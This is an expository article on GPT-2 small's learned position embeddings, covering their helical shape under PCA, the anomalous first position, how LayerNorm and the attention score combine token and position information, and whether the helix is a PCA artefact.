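# GPT-2's learned position embeddings: their helical shape, the anomalous first position, and the attention patterns they produce

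## How GPT-2 represents position and how attention reads it

GPT-2 is a language model, released by OpenAI in 2019, that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. It is a transformer, a type of neural network whose central operation, attention, compares the tokens of a text with one another. Attention by itself takes almost no account of token order, so during training GPT-2 also learns a vector for each of the 1,024 positions in its input. The model adds these vectors, called position embeddings, to the vectors for the tokens at those positions. Most of the position embeddings lie along a helix, but the first is far from the others. Both features affect which earlier tokens the model attends to.

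Newer language models mostly encode position in other ways, but researchers still often study GPT-2 because its weights are public and its smallest version is small enough to examine matrix by matrix.

### Token vectors and position vectors

*Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019) describes four sizes of GPT-2. The smallest, GPT-2 small, has 12 layers, uses vectors of 768 numbers, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and accepts at most 1,024 tokens at a time. The paper gives its size as 117 million parameters, but the actual count is 124 million, the figure that later work uses. The *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook*, a tutorial for TransformerLens, a software library for inspecting such models, gives 85 million in one place, which excludes the two embedding tables.

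Those two tables supply the input. One has a row of 768 numbers for every token in the vocabulary and the other a row of 768 numbers for every position. For the token at position i the model looks up one row in each and adds them:

x_i = e_i + p_i

The token vector e_i depends only on the token, and the position embedding p_i depends only on i. The word "bank" therefore starts with the same e at positions 7 and 700, but a different p. The position table has 786,432 numbers, about 0.6% of the model. Adding e_i and p_i produces a single vector, so later computations can tell the two parts apart only to the extent that they point in different directions.

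Positions, layers and heads are numbered from 0 here. The first token is at position 0, the last possible token is at position 1023, and head 4.11 is head 11 of layer 4. Some papers count from 1, including *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026). Its position 1 is position 0 here, and its layers 4 to 11 are layers 3 to 10.

The usual way to visualize 1,024 points in a 768-dimensional space is principal component analysis (PCA). PCA subtracts the average of all the points, then finds the direction along which they spread out most, then the direction at right angles to it that captures most of the remaining spread, and so on. If the first three directions account for nearly all of the total variance, the points lie close to a three-dimensional subspace, and a three-dimensional plot loses little. The directions depend on which points are included.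 A single point far from the rest can pull one of the leading directions towards itself, and a PCA of positions 0 to 99 may find different directions from a PCA of all 1,024.

### What the layers do to the sum

The vector x_i is the starting state of the residual stream at position i, the running vector to which every layer adds its output. TransformerLens' *Exploratory Analysis Demo* defines the stream as the sum of the token embedding, the position embedding and the outputs of all layers so far. A layer consists of an attention block and an MLP block (for multilayer perceptron), and each block reads a normalised copy of the stream and adds its result back:

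x ← x + Attention(LayerNorm(x))

x ← x + MLP(LayerNorm(x))

Only the attention block moves information from one position to another. The MLP block processes each position separately. It expands the 768 numbers to 3,072, passes each of these through a smooth non-linear function, and compresses the result back to 768. Since each block only adds to the sum, p_i remains a term in it through the last block, although a later block may add something that cancels p_i, enlarges it or repeats it in another form.

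LayerNorm is the step that complicates the bookkeeping. It takes the 768 numbers of one position, subtracts their mean, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies each coordinate by a learned scale g and adds a learned shift β:

LayerNorm(x) = g ⊙ (x − mean(x)) / √(var(x) + 0.00001) + β

Here ⊙ means coordinate-wise multiplication, and the small constant, which appears in Hugging Face's default configuration for GPT-2, prevents division by zero. Multiplying x by ten leaves the output practically unchanged, so a block's computation depends on how the residual vector's coordinates compare with each other, not on the vector's length.

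The model divides by the standard deviation of the whole sum e_i + p_i, so the scale of p_i when it reaches the attention block depends on the token at that position. Suppose the coordinates of p_i have variance 1 and are uncorrelated with those of e_i. If the token vector has variance 3, the total variance is 4 and p_i is scaled to half its size; with a token vector of variance 8, it is scaled to a third. A position vector therefore contributes less when the token vector is long. Baroni, Khara and colleagues (2025) write in *Transformers Don’t Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* that layer normalization's role in a trained model is poorly understood and that the step is one of the obstacles to interpreting the model. Analysts often treat the divisor as a constant, an approximation whose error can vary from token to token.

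### The attention score

Each attention block contains 12 heads that work in parallel, each with its own learned matrices. Write x̂_i for the residual stream at position i after LayerNorm. A head multiplies x̂_i by a 768-by-64 matrix W_Q and adds a constant vector b_Q to get a query of 64 numbers. In the same way it computes a key from W_K and b_K, and a value from W_V and b_V. The score that position i gives to position j is the dot product of the query at i with the key at j (multiply matching numbers, then add up), divided by the square root of 64:

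s_ij = (x̂_i W_Q + b_Q) · (x̂_j W_K + b_K) / √64

A large score means that the query and key point in similar directions. Before the scores are converted to attention weights, the causal mask removes every position after i, usually by subtracting a very large number from its score. Position i can therefore attend only to positions 0 through i. Position 0 can attend only to itself, so its attention weight on itself is exactly 1 in every head, whatever the scores are.

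The softmax function turns the remaining scores into weights that add up to 1:

a_ij = exp(s_ij) / (exp(s_i0) + exp(s_i1) + … + exp(s_ii))

The head then uses these weights to average the values at positions 0 to i, and a final matrix converts the average into a 768-number vector that is added to the residual stream.

In this procedure, only the mask depends on token order. Without position embeddings, the last token of "the dog bit the man today" would receive the same output from layer 0 as the last token of "the man bit the dog today", because the head would compare the same query with the same collection of keys. Any information about word order that the mask doesn't provide must therefore come from p.

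In layer 0 one can see exactly where it enters. Let e′_i and p′_i stand for the token vector and the position embedding after LayerNorm has centred them, divided them by their common standard deviation and applied the scale g. The shift β adds the same vector to every x̂, so one can absorb it into b_Q and b_K without changing any score. Multiplying out the brackets gives

8 s_ij = (e′_i W_Q)·(e′_j W_K) + (e′_i W_Q)·(p′_j W_K) + (p′_i W_Q)·(e′_j W_K) + (p′_i W_Q)·(p′_j W_K) + b_Q·(e′_j W_K) + b_Q·(p′_j W_K) + q_i·b_K

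where q_i is the complete query at position i. Each term allows a head to do something different.

| Term (query side – key side) | What it can express |
|---|---|
| content – content | this token looks for that token, for instance an earlier copy of itself |
| content – position | this token looks at certain places |
| position – content | from this place, certain tokens score higher |
| position – position | this place looks at that place, for instance the one just before it |
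| query bias – content | every query favours certain tokens |
| query bias – position | every query favours certain places |
| anything – key bias | nothing, since softmax cancels it |

The term in the last row, q_i·b_K, has no effect on the attention weights. For a fixed query position i, it does not depend on the key position j, so it adds the same amount c to the score of every key. This multiplies the softmax's numerator and every term in its denominator by exp(c), which cancels. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 give weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and so do scores of 12, 11 and 10. Setting b_K to zero in every head of GPT-2 would therefore leave the model's predictions unchanged.

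The query bias, by contrast, contributes a term, b_Q·(x̂_j W_K), that depends on j, so the softmax does not cancel it. The term does not depend on i, so it raises or lowers a given key's score by the same amount for every query that can attend to that key. Ran-Milo and colleagues expand the score into four terms, without separating token from position, and single out this one in explaining the attention sink, the heavy attention that later tokens give to position 0.

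Position and token terms add in the attention score, so their effects on the attention weight multiply, because the exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials. If the position terms favour one key over another by a score of 2, that key gets exp(2), or about 7.4, times the weight, all else being equal. An opposite preference of 2 from the token terms would cancel this advantage. *Contextual attention heads in the first layer of GPT-2* uses this to write first-layer attention as a positional factor times a content-dependent factor, divided by the sum of such products over all visible keys.

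After layer 0, token and position information no longer separate cleanly. The residual stream at position j also contains information that earlier heads copied from other positions, along with the outputs of the MLP blocks, and some of this depends on both token and position together. One can still write the stream as a sum and expand the attention score, but must estimate which part of the sum is positional.

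### Positional and content-based attention

A definition of content-based and positional attention that works in any layer has to describe how attention responds to changes in the input. Attention is content-based if it changes when the tokens change but their positions do not, and positional if it depends only on where the tokens are. Suppose a head at position 10 attends mostly to the word at position 4, and we swap that word with the one at position 8. The attention is content-based if it moves to position 8 and positional if it stays at position 4. Attention in many heads will depend on both words and positions. Even a head with only position terms in its score may shift its attention slightly when the words change, because LayerNorm lets the token influence the size of the positional part.

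An attention pattern's appearance is a poor guide to how the head selects tokens. In one TransformerLens demonstration, GPT-2 small receives sequences of 50 random tokens, each sequence repeated once. Throughout the second copy, head 5.5 attends strongly to the token 49 positions back, which is the one that followed the current token in the first copy. This appears on a plot as a diagonal stripe, which a head that selected tokens by distance would also produce. When the repeated sequence is 20 tokens long, the stripe is 19 positions back, because the head depends on the repetition rather than on a fixed distance.

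### What stood at position 0 during training

GPT-2's vocabulary includes an endoftext token, number 50,256, which marks the boundary between documents. Many experiments on the model place it at the start of the prompt, and some accounts of the position embeddings explain this as matching how OpenAI trained the model. If that were right, the embedding for position 0 would have appeared with only one token throughout training, and its unusual properties might be due as much to endoftext as to being first.

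The evidence suggests the opposite, though none of it is a plain statement from OpenAI. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, a developer who retrained the largest model from scratch wrote that the GPT-2 paper did not explain the input pipeline, and that joining texts with endoftext tokens was an "educated guess". *OpenGPT-2*, a separate replication, reports several failed attempts to get details of the model and its evaluation from Radford and colleagues.

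OpenAI may have cut GPT-2's training windows from a continuous stream of text, as it did for the models before and after it. It trained GPT, the 2018 predecessor, on randomly sampled contiguous sequences of 512 tokens, and Radford and colleagues write that GPT-2 "largely follows" that model, listing changes to the normalisation, initialisation, vocabulary, context length and batch size. For GPT-3, OpenAI filled every training window completely, packing several documents into one window when they were short. If GPT-2's windows also came from a continuous stream, a window could begin anywhere, most often in the middle of a document. The training set held slightly over 8 million documents in 40 gigabytes, or about 5,000 bytes (a little over 1,000 tokens) per document. Under random cutting, endoftext would therefore have been at position 0 in about one window in a thousand.

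According to TransformerLens, OpenAI also did not train GPT-2 with a token prepended to each input. The library's developers know the model well but did not train it. Still, their claim fits the other evidence, and it is more credible because their own library is responsible for much of the prepending. TransformerLens adds endoftext to every prompt by default. Its stated reason is that attention weights must add up to 1, so an inactive head still has to put its attention somewhere, normally on the first token. Putting endoftext there keeps the first real word from serving that purpose. In the library's example, GPT-2 small has to complete a sentence about Claire and Mary with the right name. TransformerLens reports that with endoftext in front, the right name leads the wrong one by 6.75 in raw output score, or odds of roughly 850 to 1. Without it, the lead falls to 2.78, or about 16 to 1.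 The size of this difference means little, because the example is a single sentence and its opening name splits into two tokens.

The convention affects how experiments should be read. It shifts every word one place to the right, so " cat" in "The cat sat on the mat" is at position 2 instead of position 1. It also means that position 0 always holds endoftext in these prompts, so a head that attends there could be responding to the token or to the position. Attention to the previous token is ambiguous in the same way. That token is often the first half of a word or name that the current token completes, so the head could be responding to its meaning or its position.

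## The shape of the position embeddings

The table of position embeddings is the same for every prompt, so one can study it without running GPT-2 on any text. Its 1,024 rows are points in a 768-dimensional space, and most of them lie close to a curve that fits in three dimensions. If the vectors were unrelated to one another, the points would spread out over hundreds of dimensions.

### A helix in three dimensions

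Yedidia (2023), in *GPT-2′s positional embedding matrix is a helix*, applied PCA to the table. In GPT-2 small, three principal components account for about 90% of the variance, and plotting the positions along them shows a helix, a curve that circles an axis while moving along it. The positions run in order from one end of the helix to the other. Yedidia points out that an engineer writing such a table could have used a single coordinate that counted up from 0 to 1,023. The learned embeddings use more dimensions than that, but far fewer than the 768 available.

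Position 0 is always an outlier from the curve, so Yedidia leaves it out of every plot. He connects this with the endoftext token, but the evidence about GPT-2's training makes that explanation doubtful. The last position, 1023, is also an outlier, and Yedidia did not know why. The same thing happens in a much smaller transformer with two layers and no MLP blocks, whose position embeddings also form a helix. *Positional Embeddings in a 2-layer attention-only transformer model* reports that position 1023 lies near the origin of the plot, and suggests that the last embedding may matter less because no later token ever attends to it. Some training code also skips the prediction made at position 1023, because in a window of exactly 1,024 tokens the next token is outside the window. With such code, the embedding would receive no training signal and would stay close to its small random starting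 value. It is not known whether OpenAI's code worked this way.

At the early end of the helix, some points are scattered off the curve. Yedidia suspected that the first positions use different directions from the rest, and tested this by dropping the first 100 and repeating the PCA on the remaining 924. The scatter disappeared, and three dimensions captured a substantially larger share of the variance. A separate PCA of only the first 100 positions shows the first few spaced far apart. Both results suggest that GPT-2 distinguishes its earliest positions more sharply than later ones, partly in dimensions that the helix does not use.

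Yedidia made the same plots for nine models. Four are OpenAI's GPT-2 models, and five are versions that Stanford researchers trained on OpenWebText, a public imitation of OpenAI's private training set. All show a clear helix except GPT-2 XL, the largest, whose curve is only faintly helical. Stanford's helices are shakier and have more loops than OpenAI's, and three dimensions capture less of their variance. Dropping the first 100 positions hardly changes them. The Stanford models share GPT-2's design, so that design does not determine the number of loops. Yedidia guesses that something in the training causes the difference, but does not identify it.

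*What Do Position Embeddings Learn?* (2020) measured how many dimensions are needed to capture a given share of several models' position embeddings, and found that GPT-2 needs fewer than RoBERTa, while BERT needs a very large number. BERT and RoBERTa are encoders, in which each token can attend to tokens both before and after it, and the paper suggests that their position embeddings may hold information about more than position. *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context* (2023) found a related difference in the models' internal states, where the position-dependent part has a more complex circular shape in BERT than in GPT-2, BLOOM or Llama 2. The paper says this is likely due to BERT's different training objective.

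### One coordinate at a time

The structure is also visible without PCA if one plots each of GPT-2 small's 768 coordinates against position, from 0 to 1023. Most of the curves stay close to zero. Among the 60 or so coordinates that vary most, some are nearly straight lines, rising or falling at similar rates. Others are waves with a period of about 512 positions, half the context, and their peaks are spread almost evenly over that period. The waves compress slightly at both ends of the context. Over the first ten or so positions, some coordinates follow neither pattern, which is consistent with the fraying in Yedidia's plots.

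The original 2017 transformer computed its position vectors from sine and cosine functions of many different frequencies instead of learning them. GPT-2 small mostly uses one frequency with many different phases, along with the straight lines. It also stores each kind of curve many times.

The waves have fairly straight sides, so they resemble triangle waves more than sine waves. Teplica (2023) notes in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Counting in Distil-GPT2* that GPT-2's position embeddings look approximately like triangle waves in single coordinates and like smooth helices under PCA. A formula for the helix helps explain how both can be true.

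### A formula for the curve

An idealised version of the curve in GPT-2 small is

p_i = c + a·i·u + r(cos ωi·v + sin ωi·w), with ω = 2π/512

Here u, v and w are mutually perpendicular unit vectors in the 768-dimensional space, and the vector c is the same for every position. The term a·i·u moves the point a distance a along the axis with each step. The last term moves it around a circle of radius r by 360/512, or about 0.7, degrees per step, so the 1,024 positions make two full turns. Positions 512 apart, such as 100 and 612, are at the same angle on the circle, and only the movement along the axis separates them.

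Coordinate k of this vector is

c_k + a·u_k·i + A_k cos(ωi − φ_k)

where A_k = r√(v_k² + w_k²) and the phase φ_k depends on the ratio of w_k to v_k. Each coordinate is therefore a straight line plus a wave of period 512. If u_k is large and A_k small, the coordinate looks like a line, and if A_k is large and u_k small, it looks like a wave. Dozens of coordinates can have dozens of different phases and still need only the two directions v and w, because any wave of a given period is a mixture of one sine and one cosine.

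This also explains why PCA smooths out the triangles. A triangle wave is a sum of sine waves. The slowest, which has the same period as the triangle, accounts for about 98.6% of the variance, and a wave three times as fast accounts for most of the rest. When the phases are spread evenly over the coordinates, the faster waves are orthogonal to v and w, so they appear in later principal components, and a plot of the first three shows hardly any trace of the corners.

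PCA recovers the three-dimensional space that contains the helix, but its components need not match u, v and w. Over two complete turns, the position number i and the sine wave have a correlation of about 0.39 in absolute value. PCA's components are uncorrelated, so they have to mix the axis with the circle.

Regular patterns continue beyond the third component. Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo (2025), in *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction*, ran GPT-2 on 128 book passages of 1,024 tokens and averaged the internal states at each position over the passages and over layers 2 to 8. They reduced the averages to six principal components and plotted all 15 pairs. Every plot shows a clear pattern across positions. They conclude that the structure has more than three dimensions, although their evidence comes from the middle of the model rather than from the position table.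 The extra patterns could come from the fast waves in the table, from whatever layers 0 to 8 add, or both. It is unclear which model they used, because the paper names GPT-2 Large but describes 12 layers, the number in GPT-2 small. PCA can also produce waves from other smooth curves, so the plots alone don't show how many of these dimensions GPT-2 uses.

### Why similarity rises and falls with distance

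People had seen signs of the helix before 2023. According to Yedidia, someone had noted in a Reddit post that many individual coordinates look roughly like sine waves, and Lukas Finnveden had noticed a periodic pattern in the cosine similarity between positions. The cosine similarity of two vectors is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. In GPT-2, it falls, rises and falls again as two positions move apart, rather than falling steadily.

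The formula predicts this. Suppose for simplicity that the middle of the helix's axis is level with the origin, so that the position along u is a(i − 511.5), and write c′ for the rest of c, which we take to be at right angles to u, v and w. In the dot product of p_i and p_j, all products of different directions are then zero, which leaves

p_i · p_j = |c′|² + a²(i − 511.5)(j − 511.5) + r²(cos ωi cos ωj + sin ωi sin ωj)

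By a standard identity, the last bracket equals cos ω(i − j), so

p_i · p_j = |c′|² + a²(i − 511.5)(j − 511.5) + r² cos ω(i − j)

The cosine term depends only on the distance between the positions. It is highest at distance 0, falls to zero at 128 and to its minimum at 256, then returns to its maximum at 512. If the vectors have similar lengths, their cosine similarity varies with distance in the same way.

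The middle term depends on where the two positions are and on the distance between them. It is positive if both lie in the same half of the context and negative if they lie in different halves. Averaged over all pairs at distance d, it is about a²[(1024 − d)²/12 − d²/4], which is positive up to a distance of about 375 and negative beyond that. Similarity should therefore recover only partly at distance 512, by an amount that depends on how large a is relative to r.

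The straight-line distance between two points on the helix is simpler:

|p_i − p_j|² = a²(i − j)² + 2r²(1 − cos ω(i − j))

The distance between the embeddings of positions i and j on the helix depends only on i − j. Positions 200 and 210 are as far apart as positions 700 and 710, because moving along the helix amounts to a rotation and a shift, and neither changes distances.

Luo and Love (2025), in *Giving LLMs too much RoPE*, computed the similarities for pretrained GPT-2 models, both for individual pairs of positions and averaged by distance. They found smooth oscillations at all model sizes and wrote that earlier research and blog posts had noted the pattern without clearly explaining it. The helix explains the oscillations in GPT-2 small, since any table with this shape must have them, but it doesn't explain why training produced the shape.

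Luo and Love's comparison with other models shows that learned position embeddings do not always oscillate in similarity as GPT-2's do. OPT is a family of models trained on general text, also with learned position embeddings. Its 350-million-parameter model oscillates much as GPT-2 does, but its 125-million-parameter model and its larger models do not. In Galactica, trained on academic papers, the smaller models oscillate, while similarity in the 6.7-billion-parameter model comes closer to a simple decline. CodeParrot has GPT-2's architecture but was trained on Python code, and its small version oscillates in a different pattern from GPT-2 small. In models of GPT-2 small's size trained on neuroscience articles, similarity declines weakly over about 450 positions, dips below zero and then returns to it. The training text seems to matter, but these models also differ from GPT-2 in other ways,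 such as how long they trained, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the text.

Halvdansson (2025), in *What do learned positional embeddings look like?*, trained a smaller model, with 89 million parameters and only 256 positions, on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Nearby positions got similar vectors, as expected, but the individual coordinates were much noisier than sine waves.

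### Separation from the token vectors

Later computations can separate token from position only to the extent that the two vary along different directions, which they mostly do. Singular value decomposition is one way to check this. Like PCA, it lists directions in order of how much of a table they capture, but it doesn't subtract the average first. About 30 directions capture the position table very well, while the token table spreads over many more.

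The next step is to measure how much of each of the token table's 768 directions lies inside the 30-dimensional space of positions. A score of 1 means the direction lies entirely inside that space, and 0 means it is at right angles to it. A random direction would score about 30/768, or 0.04. In GPT-2 small, high scores occur mainly among the directions that the token vectors use least, so position information occupies directions in which the tokens barely differ.

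The strongest directions in the token embeddings also overlap slightly with the coordinates that encode position. This is probably because the token vectors have a large average, which points almost exactly along the strongest direction and is not zero in those coordinates. An overlap of this kind does little to confuse token with position, since every token contributes roughly the same constant.

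The separation even shows up in individual coordinates, although two sets of directions can be at right angles while each uses all 768 coordinates. If we keep the 60 coordinates that are most active in the position table and set the rest of that table to zero, the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, hardly changes. So about 60 numbers per position hold nearly everything that GPT-2 small needs from the table.

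The reverse experiment takes the token vectors and removes their most positional coordinates. Removing more of them generally raises the loss, but removing only about the first 30 lowers it slightly. Training should already have found such an easy improvement, except that GPT-2 uses the same token table to represent the input tokens and to score candidates for the next token. Training could not change one use without the other, whereas the experiment changes only the input. The small token values in these coordinates may help with the output while adding noise to the position signal at the input.

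Making both changes at once, with a cut-off of 60, leaves the token and position embeddings with no coordinates in common. The loss then rises by about the sum of the increases from each change alone. This suggests that GPT-2 small uses roughly 55 coordinates for position and 670 for tokens, with about 40 more that contain little of either. This is close to storing the two vectors side by side instead of adding them.

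Two simpler measurements also suggest that token vectors and position embeddings are separated. Yedidia plotted token vectors along the three main components of the position table and found them concentrated away from the position embeddings. Gibson (2025) reports in *Positional embeddings in GPT-2 lie near(ish) the surface of a hypersphere* that the highest cosine similarity between any token vector and any position embedding is 0.15. The token in that pair is a glitch token, a vocabulary entry that the model handles strangely, often because it rarely occurred in training. This maximum alone is weak evidence that training pushed the two apart, because random vectors in 768 dimensions are also nearly at right angles. Among 51 million independent random pairs, about the number of token-position combinations, the highest cosine similarity would be around 0.2. The singular directions and the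 deletion experiments are better evidence, because random vectors would not produce those results.

### Steady norms and LayerNorm

Separate directions do not prevent the interference that comes from LayerNorm, whose divisor depends on token and position together. For a centred vector that divisor is proportional to the norm, or length, so the token's part of the result, leaving aside the learned scale and shift, is proportional to

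e_i / |e_i + p_i|

LayerNorm divides by the size of the summed token and position embeddings, so a longer position embedding makes the token's part smaller. Suppose a token vector and a position embedding each have norm 3 and are at right angles. Their sum has norm √18, or about 4.2, and LayerNorm scales the token's part to 0.71 of a standard length. If the embedding at another position had norm 6, the token's part would be only 0.45 of that length, so the same word would enter the attention block with much less strength there.

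Gibson found that this hardly happens over most of the context. Plots for GPT-2 small, medium and large show that after about the first 100 positions the norms of the position embeddings vary only moderately. Together with the near-right angles, this simplifies the denominator:

|e_i + p_i|² = |e_i|² + 2e_i · p_i + |p_i|² ≈ |e_i|² + C²

The dot product can be dropped because it is small. Even at the extreme cosine of 0.15, with two vectors of equal norm, ignoring it changes the result by only about 7%. The constant C can replace |p_i| because the position embeddings' norms vary little. The remaining expression depends on the token but not on the position. In the example above, a position embedding 10% longer than usual would weaken the token's part by about 5%, whereas one twice as long would weaken it by 37%.

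The approximation removes only half of the entanglement, since the position's part of the result, p_i/√(|e_i|² + C²), still depends on the token. But because the norms of the position embeddings are nearly constant, a given token weakens the position signal by about the same amount at every position. An analyst can therefore correct for LayerNorm once per token, rather than once for every combination of token and position.

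The ideal helix does not have constant norms. In the formula above,

|p_i|² = |c′|² + r² + a²(i − 511.5)²

which is smallest in the middle of the context and largest at the ends. If c′ were zero and the helix extended as far along its axis in each direction as its radius, the norms at the ends would be 41% larger than in the middle. For the norms to stay steady, the helix must be short compared with its radius, or c′ must be large, or the loops must narrow towards the ends. One commenter on Yedidia's post noticed that the radius varies in some of the plots, and asked whether something in training pulls the vectors towards a constant norm. Gibson argues that the model has an incentive to keep norms steady, because doing so limits the mixing of content and position. The plots are compatible with that incentive, but they do not show that it shaped the table.

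The argument also does not extend to the start of the context, because the norms are less uniform over the first 100 positions, with position 0 the most extreme. In this range, the same word can enter layer 0's attention block with a different strength depending on its position.

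## Whether the helix is real and why training produces it

A PCA plot that curls is weak evidence of a helix, because PCA tends to turn any smooth sequence of vectors into waves. Researchers in several fields have mistaken those waves for discoveries. Population geneticists, for example, read waves in PCA maps of human genes as traces of ancient migrations, and later work found that they resemble mathematical artefacts. In *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (2023), a commentary on Shinn's paper about such "phantom oscillations", Dyer and Kording warn that PCA optimises specific statistical features of the data, which need not match the most intuitive explanation.

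### Why PCA produces waves

The effect follows from a short calculation. Let K be the 1,024-by-1,024 table of dot products between the position embeddings after their average is subtracted from each. A principal component gives each position one coordinate. The list of these 1,024 coordinates is an eigenvector of K, so multiplying it by K scales it by a constant λ. Components with larger λ capture more variance.

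Suppose that each entry of K depends only on the distance between its two positions, so that K_ij = f(i − j) and f(d) = f(−d). K then has a single value all along each diagonal, which makes it a Toeplitz matrix. Multiplying it by a wave cos(θj + φ) gives, with d = i − j,

Σ f(d) cos(θi + φ − θd) = cos(θi + φ) Σ f(d) cos θd + sin(θi + φ) Σ f(d) sin θd

If the sum includes −d for every d, the terms of the last sum cancel in pairs, because the sine changes sign and f does not. That leaves the original wave times a constant:

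λ(θ) = Σ f(d) cos θd

Waves are therefore eigenvectors of K, exactly so if the positions form a ring and the wave fits round it a whole number of times. In a row, positions near either end lack neighbours on one side, so the cancellation is incomplete and the eigenvectors are only approximately waves. The approximation improves as the row gets longer relative to the distance over which similarity fades.

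This calculation does not involve language, training or rotation. *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* (Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein, 2018) applies a related argument to a random walk, a path in which each step takes a new random direction. In many dimensions, the walk's coordinate along component k is a cosine that completes k/2 cycles, and the component captures 6/(π²k²) of the variance. The first three components capture 61%, 15% and 7%, or 83% together. The 90% that Yedidia found for GPT-2 small is unremarkable by that standard. The comparison is rough because the formula assumes many more dimensions than steps, whereas GPT-2 small has 768 dimensions for 1,024 positions.

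Plotting any two principal components of a random walk against each other gives a Lissajous curve, the looping figure made by combining two oscillations at right angles. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein confirmed this with a walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions. They also analysed a walk with a constant pull towards the centre. This walk eventually wanders at a nearly fixed distance from the centre, and its principal components are still waves. A path with no regular rotation can therefore have both steady norms and a curled plot.

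Diaconis, Goel and Holmes (2008), in *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods*, found the same kind of curve in voting records. They measured how often 401 members of the US House of Representatives disagreed in 669 votes in 2005, and mapped these disagreements in three dimensions using multidimensional scaling, a relative of PCA that starts from distances. Each party formed a horseshoe. In their model, the members lie on a straight line from left to right. The line bends because the analysis replaces the distance d with 1 − exp(−d), which levels off and makes all distant pairs look about equally dissimilar. With exact distances, the method would return the straight line. The horseshoe therefore shows the members' real order, while its bend comes only from the lack of information about long distances.

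A theorem in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context* extends the point to position vectors. If the cosine similarities between positions change smoothly, a few slow waves can approximate them, and the error shrinks quickly as more waves are added. In GPT-2's internal states, averaged at each position over many texts, the three lowest frequencies account for 95.4% of the similarity pattern and the ten lowest for 99.7%. Low dimension and slow waves both follow from smoothness, so they are not independent findings about GPT-2.

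### Evidence that does not depend on PCA

PCA projects the points without bending them, so the waves in a plot are present in the data along the plotted directions. They could reflect a regular rotation or just a smooth path. The raw position table helps to decide which, because a helix and a random walk look very different before PCA.

In a random walk, each coordinate wanders independently, and regular waves appear only when PCA combines many coordinates. In GPT-2 small, dozens of individual coordinates form waves even before PCA, all with a period of about 512 positions.

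The distances also differ from those on a random walk, where the average squared distance between two points grows in proportion to the number of steps between them. Similarity in the voting data likewise only fades with distance. In GPT-2, cosine similarity falls and then partly recovers, and the raw dot products in *Positional Embeddings in a 2-layer attention-only transformer model* also fall at first and then oscillate.

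When similarity fades steadily with distance, as exp(−d/σ) does, the formula for λ(θ) gives the largest values for the slowest waves, and λ declines roughly as 1/(1 + σ²θ²) as the waves get faster. The leading components of a random walk therefore complete half a cycle, one cycle and one and a half cycles, with only one component at each speed. The idealised helix has both a sine and a cosine at the same speed. This pair can outrank the slower waves only if λ has a peak at θ = 2π/512, which requires the similarities to oscillate with a period of 512 positions. PCA finds the circle in GPT-2 small because the embedding table contains a strong oscillation.

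The number of loops in a plot is less reliable. It depends on which positions are included, how PCA mixes the axis with the circle, and which components are plotted, since two waves of different frequencies cross when plotted against each other, even without any rotation. For GPT-2 small, the period in the raw coordinates independently gives two turns. Yedidia's post gives no such evidence for the additional loops he saw in the Stanford models.

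PCA plots can also hide oscillation that is present. GPT-2 XL looks only faintly helical in Yedidia's plot, but Luo and Love found oscillating similarities in GPT-2 models of every size. In GPT-2 XL, the oscillation may be spread over more than three directions, or the leading components may capture other variation.

A stronger test would fit a helix to some positions and use it to predict others. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) did something similar with the number vectors of GPT-J, another language model. It fitted a helix to the numbers that do not end in 3, then projected 3, 13 and so on up to 93 into the same space, where they landed close to their expected places. For GPT-2's positions, it would be better to hold out a long block than scattered points, because any smooth curve will predict position 603 from 602 and 604, but only a periodic one will predict positions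 612 to 1,023 from positions 100 to 611.

### From equal distances to a helix

If the distance between two position embeddings depends only on i − j, then a single rigid motion, some combination of rotation and shift, carries every position to the next. Repeating a small rigid motion can trace a line, a circle, a helix, or a curve that goes round several circles at different speeds while also moving along an axis. Explaining why training made distances depend on i − j would therefore explain much of GPT-2's helix, but not why one circle dominates or why the curve goes round it twice.

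A researcher at Jane Street, a trading firm, reached a related result by asking which designs for position encodings are possible. The properties a desirable encoding should have lead to a one-parameter group, a set of transformations in which moving by k places and then by l places is the same as moving by k + l places. Only a few families of encodings satisfy this.

One proposed reason for training to favour such a curve is that GPT-2 often needs to look back a fixed number of places. On a circle,

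cos ω(i − k) = cos ωk · cos ωi + sin ωk · sin ωi

sin ω(i − k) = cos ωk · sin ωi − sin ωk · cos ωi

The multipliers cos ωk and sin ωk depend on k but not on i, so the same matrix converts every position's vector into the vector for the position k places earlier. According to *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026), this is why a model with the original, fixed sinusoids could learn to attend by relative position. The post on the two-layer model suggests that a learned helix serves the same purpose.

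This does not yet explain the curl, because a fixed shift along a straight line also converts every position into an earlier one. A straight line would, however, limit the attention scores. If the positional part of a key moved along a line in proportion to its position j, the score from any given query would be linear in j, so it would always be highest at one end of the visible range, at position 0 or at the current position i. No query could score position i − 3 above both i − 2 and i − 4.

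Some curvature solves the problem, but it need not be a helix. On a parabola with coordinates j and j², a head could use the score

−(i − k − j)² = −(i − k)² + 2(i − k)j − j²

which peaks at j = i − k. The term −(i − k)² is the same for every key, so softmax cancels it, and the rest is a dot product between a query that depends on i and a key that depends on j. The need to look back k places thus counts against a straight line without singling out a helix. Nor does it help to know that heads in the finished model use the curve in this way, since they would have adapted to whatever shape the table took.

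### Limited room

A line and a parabola also extend far from their starting point. Two turns of a circle with radius r have a length of 4πr, or about 12.6r. Stretched into a straight line with the same spacing between positions, they would extend 6.3r from the middle in each direction, whereas every point on the circle is only r from the centre. The greater distance is a problem in GPT-2 because a long position embedding reduces the token embedding's contribution after LayerNorm.

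LayerNorm also squeezes the positions on a line together. If the line passes through the origin, all positions on the same side of the origin have the same direction, and LayerNorm, which removes length, would make them identical apart from the token's contribution. If the line misses the origin by a distance h, a point at distance x from the line's nearest point to the origin differs from that nearest point in direction by arctan(x/h). Moving from x = h to x = 2h changes this angle from 45 to 63 degrees, but moving from 5h to 6h changes it only from 79 to 80.5. On a circle centred on the origin, equal steps change the angle by equal amounts.

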